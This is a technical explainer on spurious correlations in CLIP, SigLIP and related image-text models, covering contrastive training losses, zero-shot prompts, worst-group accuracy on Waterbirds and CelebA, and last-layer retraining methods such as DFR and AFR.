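# Spurious correlations in CLIP and other language-supervised image models

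## What are CLIP, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2021. Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of classes, such as the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. CLIP learned from photographs and the text that accompanied them on the internet, which is called language supervision. It can sort new images into any classes a user can name. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, list image search, content moderation, recommendation engines and image generators among the systems that now depend on such models. They tested 194 publicly available models from 16 families.

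A spurious correlation links a class in some set of images to a feature that does not define the class. For example, most photographs of ducks also show water. A model that predicts "duck" whenever a picture contains water will do well on those photographs and badly on a duck in a car park. The bird's shape is a core feature because it defines the class. The water is a spurious feature, and the rule "water means duck" is a shortcut that works only while the correlation holds.

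### How CLIP learns from captions

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from public internet sources. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. These vectors are called embeddings. Both encoders scale their embeddings to length one, so the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

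The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Models are named after their image encoders, so RN50 uses a 50-layer ResNet and ViT-L/14 uses a large Vision Transformer with patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

At each training step the model takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs (32,768 in the original CLIP) and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Of these $N^2$ combinations, $N$ are true pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption, and $t$ for a scale factor that the model also learns. The symmetric contrastive loss is then

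$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. Uniform guessing gives a loss of $\log N$, about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768, and perfect matching gives a loss of zero. Any visual detail that helps identify the right caption lowers the loss, whether it belongs to the object or to its surroundings.

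Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this competition within the batch by a separate yes-or-no question for each combination. Their model is SigLIP, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for every other combination. (The sign of $b$ here follows the paper's pseudocode; the equation printed in the paper has it the other way round.) The learned bias $b$ is there because false pairs vastly outnumber true ones. It starts at −10, so an untrained model gives an unrelated image and text a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of belonging together, which is close to the real share of true pairs in a large batch. Without it, the first training steps would go mostly into correcting that imbalance.

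Training with the sigmoid loss takes less memory because no term needs a sum over the whole batch. In the 2023 experiments, it clearly beat the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000 and roughly matched it above that. Those comparisons covered ImageNet accuracy and the retrieval of images by text, so they don't show whether the choice of loss affects shortcuts. The successor model, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), does address bias, but through its training data, a more diverse mixture that includes de-biasing techniques.

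### Zero-shot classification, linear probes and fine-tuning

For zero-shot classification, the user writes one text prompt per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder turns the prompts into embeddings $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the image encoder turns the picture into $x$, and the prediction is the class $c$ with the largest $x\cdot w_c$. The model is not trained on the task. A softmax over the scaled similarities gives class probabilities. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), a softmax is also usual for SigLIP, even though SigLIP is trained with a sigmoid. The bias $b$ adds the same amount to every class, so it cancels in the softmax.

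Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 with the waterbird prompt and 0.23 with the landbird prompt. If the scale $t$ is 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed, the scores are 25 and 23, and the softmax gives "waterbird" a probability of 88%. A background that changes the similarities by a few hundredths can reverse the answer.

Accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. In 2021 Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts. Evaluations still use this method. For example, Sarridis and colleagues used 80 templates for ImageNet in 2026.

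A linear probe keeps the image encoder frozen and fits a linear classifier to its embeddings, using labelled images from the task. A zero-shot classifier is also linear in the embedding. The main difference is that its weights come from the text encoder instead of being fitted to labelled images. Fine-tuning updates the image encoder as well. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging a pretrained model because fine-tuning can hide weak features by correcting them.

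The default way to fit a probe or fine-tune a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training images without distinguishing between kinds of image. You, Min and colleagues (2024) warn in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* that fine-tuning CLIP this way can amplify spurious correlations.

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the group gap

To measure a shortcut one has to look at images where it fails. The usual method divides the data into groups, one for each combination of a class and a value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. With a second spurious feature the number doubles: UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted into scenes with other objects, has eight. A minority group is one where the usual correlation is broken and which is therefore rare in the training data. Worst-group accuracy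 (WGA) is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier $f$ handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The group gap is average accuracy minus WGA.

Two datasets dominate this research, and both tasks go back to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95%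 of the birds in each class have the matching background, compared with half in the test set.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, which Sagawa and colleagues used unaltered. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Only about 6% of the blond people in the training set are men.

Sagawa and colleagues give the size of each training set and of its smallest group. The full breakdown below comes from *SAGE* (2026), a paper on synthetic training images. *SAGE* counts the groups from the datasets' metadata, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the same numbers.

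| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
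| CelebA | woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Some of these groups are small enough to make the results noisy. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 2 points for the 642 waterbirds on land and nearly 4 points for the 180 blond men. A difference of two or three points in WGA on CelebA may therefore be noise.

### A classifier that reads only the background

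A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right, or 95%. But it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

The classifier's test accuracy depends on how it is averaged. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) count each test image once, which gives 2,897 correct out of 5,794, or 50%, and a group gap of 50 points. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which gives 95% and a gap of 95 points. Gaps from papers that average differently are therefore not comparable. WGA is the same under both methods, so it is safer to compare across papers.

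Real networks fall somewhere between this caricature and a perfect classifier. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, the same network had an average of 95.7% and a WGA of 21.3%. When they stopped training early, the average was 93.8% and the WGA 6.7%. The average varied by only 3.5 points across these runs, while WGA varied by more than 50. In 2026 *SAGE* repeated the ERM experiment with the architecture and settings of the 2019 paper and reported a WGA of 73.2%. ERM therefore has no single WGA, and comparing two encoders means little unless their training settings match.

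In CelebA, by contrast, gender alone predicts hair color poorly. Answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right on only 55% of the training images, because most of the women are not blond either. Gender can still influence a decision, since about 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. Answering "not blond" for everyone scores 85% in training and has a WGA of 0% without using gender at all. A low score on blond men can therefore come from class imbalance alone, so we have to compare it with the score on blond women before attributing it to a shortcut.

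Even then the evidence is weaker than on Waterbirds, where the experimenters chose the background independently of the individual bird. Blond men and blond women in real portraits may differ in much besides the annotated gender. (The price of the cleaner comparison is that Waterbirds consists of collages.)

### Errors from the training set and errors from pretraining

The 95% correlation in Waterbirds is a property of its 4,795 training images. The correlation can mislead a linear probe or a fine-tuned encoder, because both learn from those images. A zero-shot classifier takes its image encoder from pretraining and its class weights from the prompts, so it would make exactly the same predictions if the training set had a 50% correlation or did not exist. Radford and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021, but added that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that the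 pretraining data share with the test data.

When a zero-shot model fails on waterbirds in a forest, the cause may be the encoder or the prompts. The encoder may have learned from hundreds of millions of web pages to associate certain birds with water. The prompts may also be poorly worded. The word "waterbird" contains "water", which could by itself shift the text embedding towards pictures of lakes, and "landbird" is a poor description of a class that Sagawa and colleagues defined as every species outside a list. On CelebA, Wu and Cai contrast "blond hair" with "dark hair", though the second class also includes people with grey hair or none. Sarridis and colleagues wrote separate prompts for such cases.

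Wu and Cai offer some direct evidence that surroundings affect CLIP's predictions even without any training on the task. They removed the bird (or, in CelebA, the hair) from images and gave CLIP only the rest. CLIP's predictions tended to match those it made for the full images. This evidence is only suggestive, because the shape of the bird is still visible after it is blanked out.

Waterbirds on land are a minority group in the Waterbirds training set, but a zero-shot model isn't trained on that set, so they are not necessarily its worst group. Rebalancing the Waterbirds images, for example by retraining only the last layer on equal groups, can help a probe, while rewriting the prompts can help a zero-shot model. Neither remedy affects the other classifier.

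A classifier trained on top of CLIP can make both kinds of error, since it inherits the pretrained features and then fits them to skewed labels. Whether training helps or hurts on balance depends on the task. Wu and Cai report that training a small network on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings with ERM raised WGA on Waterbirds from the zero-shot 45.3% to 78.4%, even though the labels were badly skewed. On CelebA, the same method lowered WGA from 72.8% to 36.7%, so most of the trained network's worst-group error came from the training.

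## How uneven is CLIP across groups before any training on the task?

CLIP does worse on birds in unusual surroundings even without any training on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of OpenAI's released model on all four groups. The model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. These are drops of 18.2 and 8.6 points, with standard errors of only about 2.2 and 0.7 points. They are effects of the background, because the background in Waterbirds does not depend on the individual bird.

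Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own CLIP model on just 12 million image-caption pairs. Its accuracy on waterbirds fell from 80.2% on water backgrounds to 48.1% on land, and its accuracy on landbirds fell from 71.7% on land to 38.8% on water. Its worst group was landbirds on water, whereas OpenAI's model did worst on waterbirds on land.

Ranasinghe and colleagues obtained these scores with a modified form of zero-shot classification. They compared every location in the image with a set of prompts, which were the names of bird species and the word "background". They then dropped the locations that best matched "background" and used the rest to choose between waterbird and landbird. They describe this procedure for their own CLIP and presumably used it for OpenAI's as well.

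Newer checkpoints have large gaps too. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) used ordinary zero-shot classification, averaging 40 prompt templates per class. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs, had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 51.3%. SigLIP 2 with a ViT-B/16 encoder reached 50.9%, and a LAION model with a ConvNeXt encoder, a modern convolutional network, reached 47.2%.

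The LAION ViT-B/16 classified 76% of landbirds and 68% of waterbirds correctly, with half of each class on each background. Its worst group scored 51.3%. That group must be waterbirds, because if it were landbirds, the other landbird group would have to score about 101%. It is almost certainly the waterbirds on land, which puts waterbirds on water at about 85%. The difference of about 33 points is similar to that in the small model from 2022.

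The table below adds figures from Wu and Cai, *SAGE*, *Clarify* (2024) and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), which all used zero-shot models as baselines for methods that reduce such gaps. ALIGN is a model of the same type as CLIP, trained on 1.8 billion pairs, and AltCLIP is CLIP with a different text encoder. Each cell gives WGA, with average accuracy in brackets, both in percent. Where a "CLIP" entry lists only an architecture, the source's results table does not name the training data.

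| Checkpoint | Prompts | Source and year | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | species names, scored by location | Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2022 | 70.1 (91.3, computed from the groups) | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 12 million pairs | species names, scored by location | Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2022 | 38.8 (57.2, computed from the groups) | – |
| ALIGN | one per class | *Clarify*, 2024 | 50.3 (72.0) | 77.2 (81.8) |
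| AltCLIP | one per class | *Clarify*, 2024 | 35.8 (90.1) | 79.7 (82.3) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | *Clarify*, 2024 | 27.3 (88.7) | 74.3 (80.6) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025 | 26.5 (88.2) | 27.0 (85.9) |
| CLIP RN50 | one per class | *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025 | 54.2 (92.4) | 55.0 (88.0) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | Wu and Cai, 2025 | 45.3 (84.4) | 72.8 (87.6) |
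| CLIP ViT-B/16 | one per class | Wu and Cai, 2025 | 25.8 (79.8) | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | one per class | Wu and Cai, 2025 | 41.5 (69.1) | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | one per class | *SAGE*, 2026 | 27.6 (88.6) | 74.0 (80.5) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | one per class | *SAGE*, 2026 | 27.5 (80.4) | 68.9 (78.3) |
| CLIP RN50 | one per class | *SAGE*, 2026 | 41.0 (88.7) | 75.2 (81.6) |
| LAION-2B ViT-B/16 | 40 templates averaged | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 | 51.3 (74.5) | – |
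| LAION ConvNeXt-W | 40 templates averaged | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 | 47.2 (75.3) | – |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 40 templates averaged | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 | 50.9 (72.4) | – |

Every model in the table has uneven accuracy across the Waterbirds groups. On CelebA, most worst-group accuracies are between 69% and 80%, and the gap is often only a few points. AltCLIP's CelebA gap of 2.6 points is small enough to be sampling noise if its worst group is the 180 blond men.

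### Why published figures differ

CLIP's reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies, even for the same model. For ViT-L/14, three papers report about 27%, but Wu and Cai report 45.3%. For ViT-B/16, reported values range from 25.8% to 70.1%.

Part of this spread comes from the checkpoint. The name "ViT-B/16" doesn't specify the encoder's training data. Ranasinghe and colleagues' two models had the same type of image encoder and similar prompts, but their WGAs differed by 31 points. WGA also doesn't rise consistently with model size. In Wu and Cai's results, which use the same evaluation throughout, it is 41.5% for ViT-B/32, 25.8% for ViT-B/16 and 45.3% for ViT-L/14.

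The two ways of averaging also give different results for real models. The four group scores of OpenAI's model from 2022 average 91.3% when each test image counts once and 96.1% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. The group gap is 21.2 points with the first average and 26.0 points with the second.

Readers can sometimes work out which average a paper used. In one setting, *SAGE* reports an average of 92.7% and a WGA of 23.5% for ViT-B/32. The smallest test groups each have 642 of the 5,794 images. A model that gets only 23.5% of such a group right can reach at most 91.5% on the whole test set, even with no other errors. The 92.7% must therefore be a weighted average, probably based on group proportions in the training set, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of images.

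Label errors lower the scores of every zero-shot model. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the kinds of bird counted as waterbirds, such as albatrosses and terns, and Ranasinghe and colleagues expanded that list into 43 species. Caltech-UCSD Birds has at most 60 photographs per species, so these species can supply Waterbirds with at most 2,580 images. But Waterbirds has 2,663 images labeled as waterbirds, so at least 83 of those labels are wrong.

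The likely cause is a text search for "tern", which also occurs in "Eastern Towhee", "Western Meadowlark" and "Western Wood Pewee". If all photographs of these three landbirds have the waterbird label, up to 180 labels, or 7% of the class, are wrong. A zero-shot model that recognises them as landbirds would lose about 7 points of accuracy on waterbirds. A trained classifier can avoid some of this loss by learning the wrong labels.

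The backgrounds may also add noise. If a sparrow is pasted onto a photograph of a lake that already has ducks on it, "waterbird" is partly correct but counts as an error. This would lower the score for landbirds on water even if the classifier didn't rely on the water itself. It is unclear how often this happens, but running the classifier or a bird detector on the backgrounds alone would show it.

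### How much depends on the prompt

The clearest evidence on prompts comes from *SAGE*, which varied the template around the class name while keeping the encoder and images fixed. It compared three ways of using 80 general templates: averaging all of them, picking one at random, and picking, for each image, the template that gave the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarity.

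| Model | Waterbirds WGA, all 80 averaged | one at random | selected per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 41.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 34.2 | 46.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| ALIGN | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| AltCLIP | 29.6 | 34.1 | 42.6 |

For ViT-B/32, the choice of template changed worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 22.5 points, while average accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 92.7%. The group gap shrank by about a third, from 69 to 46 points. For ViT-L/14, the gap shrank by a bit less than 30%. Unlike the other two models, RN50 did best with all 80 templates.

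Averaging templates is the standard way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, but in four of these five models it gave the lowest WGA of the three methods. So a prompt that is good on average may be a poor choice for the worst group. On CelebA, the mean WGA over the five models was 73.2% with all templates, 74.9% with a random template and 80.6% with selection.

All 80 templates contain the same class names, so this comparison leaves open how much "waterbird" and "landbird" themselves contribute. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, replaced these names by 200 species names. They computed a score $\ell_s$ for each species $s$, which is the scaled similarity between the image and the prompt, and pooled the scores of each class $c$:

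$$\ell_c=\log\sum_{s\in c}e^{\ell_s}$$

They made this their main method because it was the stronger classifier. There are more than three times as many landbird as waterbird species, so if every species matched an image equally well, pooling would put the landbird class ahead by more than one unit, or about 0.012 in cosine similarity at CLIP's scale of 100. Using species names therefore removes the word "water" from the prompt but adds a small preference for landbirds.

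Naming the background in the prompt has had mixed results. When *Clarify* added group descriptions in 2024, WGA on Waterbirds fell from 27.3% to 10.4% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN, although ALIGN's average accuracy rose slightly. In 2025, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* used prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird on land." and the WGA of ViT-L/14 barely changed, from 26.5% to 25.4%.

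*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) used background words differently and had more success. It averaged each class's text embeddings over several backgrounds to get a single embedding per class. Suitable words such as "ocean" raised both WGA and average accuracy, general group names helped less, and unsuitable words lowered WGA. A baseline zero-shot WGA therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Later methods edit the prompts or embeddings more systematically.

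### What a zero-shot gap proves

A low WGA can mean that the model relies on the background, or that the class name fits the class badly. For example, this dataset labels five species of kingfisher as landbirds, so an answer of "waterbird" for a belted kingfisher counts as an error, although the bird lives by catching fish.

To separate the two explanations, consider the margin by which "waterbird" beats "landbird" for bird $b$ in scene $s$:

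$$m(b,s)=x_{b,s}\cdot(w_{\text{waterbird}}-w_{\text{landbird}})$$

CLIP predicts "waterbird" if the margin $m$ is positive. A badly fitting class name shifts a bird's margin on every background, whereas if CLIP relies on the background, the margin changes when only the scene changes.

The two effects interact. Suppose a waterbird has a margin of 0.025 on water and 0.005 on land, so the model classifies both images correctly. A different pair of class names might lower both margins by 0.010. The model would then still be right on water, at 0.015, but wrong on land, at −0.005. The background changes the margin by 0.020 with either pair of names, but only the second pair produces an error. WGA alone therefore can't measure reliance on the background, and even the drop in accuracy between backgrounds depends partly on the names.

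The most direct control is to paste the same bird onto different backgrounds and compare the margins. Any new background will move the margin a little, so the test also needs swaps within a type, such as one forest for another. The type of background matters if replacing a forest with a lake moves the margin further than replacing it with another forest. Sahoo and colleagues ran these paired swaps, with same-type controls, on OpenAI's CLIP, a LAION CLIP and SigLIP, and concluded that the background moves the margin.

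This rules out a mere offset between the class names. However, the effect could still come from the word "water" in the prompt, so it is worth repeating the swaps with species names. Ranasinghe and colleagues used species names in 2022 and still found a drop of 18 points for waterbirds, so the literal word cannot be the whole explanation. (Names such as "Pacific Loon" may of course have their own associations with water.)

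Sahoo and colleagues also looked at confidence, again with species names. They had each model abstain on the images with the smallest margins and set the threshold so that it would answer about 80% of images. The answer rate of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was then 13.3 percentage points lower in its least-answered group than overall. The difference was 22.0 points for the LAION model and 15.6 for SigLIP. When they ranked images by the highest class score instead of the margin, the differences shrank to between 4.0 and 6.2 points.

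The unevenness thus lies mostly in how the two classes compare and much less in how well the image fits its best class. Even when it could abstain, OpenAI's model got 28.1% of the answers it gave in its worst group wrong. The groups differ in the kind of bird as well as the background, so the gaps between them are weaker evidence that the model relies on the background than the paired swaps are.

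Another control leaves out the prompts altogether. Zaazou and Thomas swapped backgrounds behind the same birds and measured how far the average image embedding moved, relative to the spread of embeddings on each background:

$$\text{BSI}=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}$$

The $\mu$ are the average embeddings on backgrounds $A$ and $B$, and the $\sigma^2$ are the variances. This background sensitivity index was 30.4 for the LAION CLIP and 36.8 for SigLIP 2. Both encoders clearly represent the background, which is not in itself a flaw in a general-purpose encoder. It causes errors only if the movement has a component along $w_{\text{waterbird}}-w_{\text{landbird}}$. A classifier can therefore be good even when the index is large, so the index complements the margin test but can't replace it.

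Zaazou and Thomas made a similar test for people by pasting men and women into kitchens and onto construction sites. With all four combinations equally common, zero-shot WGA was 48.3% for the LAION CLIP and 64.2% for SigLIP 2, while average accuracy was about 71% for both. Some of the errors are probably errors in the labels, which came from a larger CLIP model that was given each person on a grey canvas. The selection spread the cases evenly over that model's levels of confidence, including some split 60% to 40% between the two labels, so its average confidence was only about 80%.

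CelebA allows no such swap because gender is not a separate part of the picture. The published averages still reveal something about the errors. In *SAGE*, ViT-L/14 gets at least 74.0% of every group right, so it misses at most 26% of the blond people. They make up only 13% of the test images and can account for no more than 3.5 points of the 19.5% total error. At least four fifths of the errors must therefore be people without blond hair whom the model called blond. (This holds under both ways of averaging.)

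*Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports a WGA of 27.0% and an average of 85.9% for the same architecture. The worst group must be blond men or blond women, because either of the other groups is so large that the average would be far lower. The model therefore misses most of a blond group, whereas in the other paper it calls too many people blond. Prompts that described the groups raised WGA to 66.9%. The two papers' results probably differ because their class prompts draw the line around "blond" in different places, so neither WGA by itself measures gender bias.

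## Does a linear classifier find better core features in CLIP than in other pretrained encoders?

Fitting a linear classifier to labelled images allows image encoders to be compared without prompts. On Waterbirds, linear classifiers can identify the kind of bird very well from CLIP's embeddings, but they do about equally well with strong encoders trained on class labels or on images alone. When the training images are biased, a linear classifier on CLIP relies heavily on the background. One on DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained on images without text or labels, seems to do so much less, although the two results come from different experiments.

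### Present in the embedding or used by the classifier

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trace worst-group accuracy (WGA) to how well the encoder represents the core feature and how much weight the last layer gives it. A classifier can therefore misclassify waterbirds pictured in a forest even if the embedding contains enough information to identify the bird.

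A toy embedding with only two numbers shows how. Let the first number be $ay$, where $y$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second $bs$, where $s$ is 1 for water and −1 for land. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the bird signal and the background signal. A linear classifier with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ is right whenever this margin is positive:

$$m=a\,w_c+b\,w_s\,(ys)$$

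The product $ys$ is 1 if the background matches the bird and −1 if it doesn't.

If all training images have matching backgrounds, the training loss depends only on the sum $a\,w_c+b\,w_s$, and either weight can make that sum large. Plain gradient descent from zero raises the two weights in the ratio $a:b$, so the margin on a mismatched image is proportional to $a^2-b^2$. If the background signal is stronger ($b>a$), the classifier gets every mismatched image wrong, even though the core feature alone would classify them all correctly.

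If half the images of each class have mismatched backgrounds, changing the sign of $w_s$ leaves the average loss the same. Because the logistic loss is convex, its minimum is then at $w_s=0$, so the classifier does not use the background feature, however strong that feature is.

With 95% matching backgrounds, training pushes $w_s$ above zero, but the push weakens once the bird signal gives confident answers by itself. So a probe on biased data tests how strong the bird signal is relative to the background, while a classifier on balanced data tests whether the bird signal is there to be read. (Real embeddings are noisier and have hundreds of dimensions.)

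### How last-layer retraining works

The standard test of what an embedding contains is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. As Izmailov and colleagues apply it, it has four steps:

1. Take a trained model and discard its final linear layer.
2. Compute the embeddings of held-out images whose class and background are both known.
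3. Draw a random subset in which all groups are the same size, and fit a logistic regression to it.
4. Repeat the third step ten times and average the weights.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so a balanced subset has at most 532. Retraining the linear classifier doesn't change the encoder, so any gain must come from information already in the embeddings.

In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues found that logistic regression could recover the core feature from some networks' representations even when the networks' own classifiers had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 0% on Dominoes, a synthetic dataset. Izmailov and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ordinary ERM and got a WGA of 68.8%, which rose to 91.1% when they retrained the last layer with DFR. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group, scored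 90.6% by itself and 90.0% after DFR. Group DRO had therefore improved the last layer, but its features were only about as good as ERM's.

Unlike DFR, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) does not require group labels for the images it trains on. Zaazou and Thomas trained a first model with ERM on 80% of the training images, then used AFR to retrain the last layer on the other 20%. AFR gives more weight to images on which the first model does poorly, because these often come from minority groups, and a parameter $\gamma$ controls how much more. They chose $\gamma$ by WGA on the validation set, so they still needed group labels for the validation images.

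A DFR score can underestimate what an encoder has computed. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), a study of convolutional networks, points out that a single coordinate of the embedding often carries information about both the object and the background. DFR can only reweight the whole coordinate, so it can't suppress the background information without losing some information about the object. The two are easier to separate one layer earlier, where the network still has separate features for different parts of the image.

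### What retraining reveals about CLIP

Zaazou and Thomas applied all of these methods to three language-supervised encoders, as baselines for their own method, which trains the encoder to ignore backgrounds. The table shows WGA on Waterbirds in percent. "95%" and "100%" are the shares of training images with a matching background. All results use the same test set.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe, 95% | Linear probe, 100% | AFR, 95% | DFR, 95% |
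|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | 51.3 | 61.6 | 24.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-W (LAION-2B) | 47.2 | 57.1 | 31.3 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 21.9 | 91.3 | 92.2 |

DFR scores almost 30 points higher than the linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/16, so the probe's errors come mostly from how it weights the features. Class imbalance is not the cause, because Zaazou and Thomas already weighted the probe's loss to make up for the larger number of landbirds.

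However, the two classifiers may not have used the same embeddings. The paper's appendix mentions features from "a fully trained ERM model" in describing DFR, which could mean the original CLIP encoder with a probe on top or an encoder fine-tuned on Waterbirds. A fine-tuned encoder with its own last layer had a WGA of 72.6%, so if DFR used fine-tuned features, the gain from retraining would be about 19 points instead of 30. Even 19 points is far more than the run-to-run variation of about one point.

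AFR comes within about two points of DFR on both CLIP encoders and within one on SigLIP 2, even though it has few counterexamples to learn from. The whole training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land, so a random 20% of it would contain about 11. The bird signal must be easy to learn if so few counterexamples are enough.

Mismatched images make up only 5% of the training set, but the two linear-probe columns show that without them WGA on CLIP ViT-B/16 falls by 37 points, to less than half its zero-shot value. A user whose training data has no mismatched images would do better to use the zero-shot classifier. The probe trained without them still uses more than the background. Using only the background would give a WGA of 0% and an average accuracy of 50%, and this probe gets 24.5% and 62.4%.

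In a separate set of runs at 100% correlation, the same checkpoint had a WGA of 19.6%, so the value is uncertain by several points. CLIP models with the same architecture but other training data did about as badly, with 20.6% for OpenAI's model, 22.3% for MetaCLIP and 20.1% for DataComp.

Zaazou and Thomas didn't run AFR or DFR at 100% correlation, where the training and validation sets contain no mismatched images. DFR can't draw a balanced subset when two of the four groups are empty, and AFR has no counterexamples to upweight. In the toy embedding above, every image constrains the same sum of weights, so reweighting the images can't separate the bird from the background. Any method that works here needs information from elsewhere, such as prompts or pictures of birds pasted onto random scenes.

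The probe did worse still on the task with men and women pasted into kitchens and onto construction sites. At 95% correlation, it lowered CLIP's WGA from the zero-shot 48.3% to 23.4%, and at 100% correlation to 5.3%, close to what a classifier would score using only the background. DFR reached 66.8%, much lower than on Waterbirds. However, the average accuracy was only 74.2%, and the labels came from another CLIP model, often with low confidence, so the lower score may reflect noisy labels more than a poor core feature.

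### Linear probes against text prompts

Zero-shot classification is also linear, with weights that the text encoder produces from the prompts. If a linear classifier trained on balanced data does well and the zero-shot classifier does poorly, the text encoder has produced poor weights. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, argue that this happens in CLIP, and that image embeddings are a better basis for classification than text embeddings.

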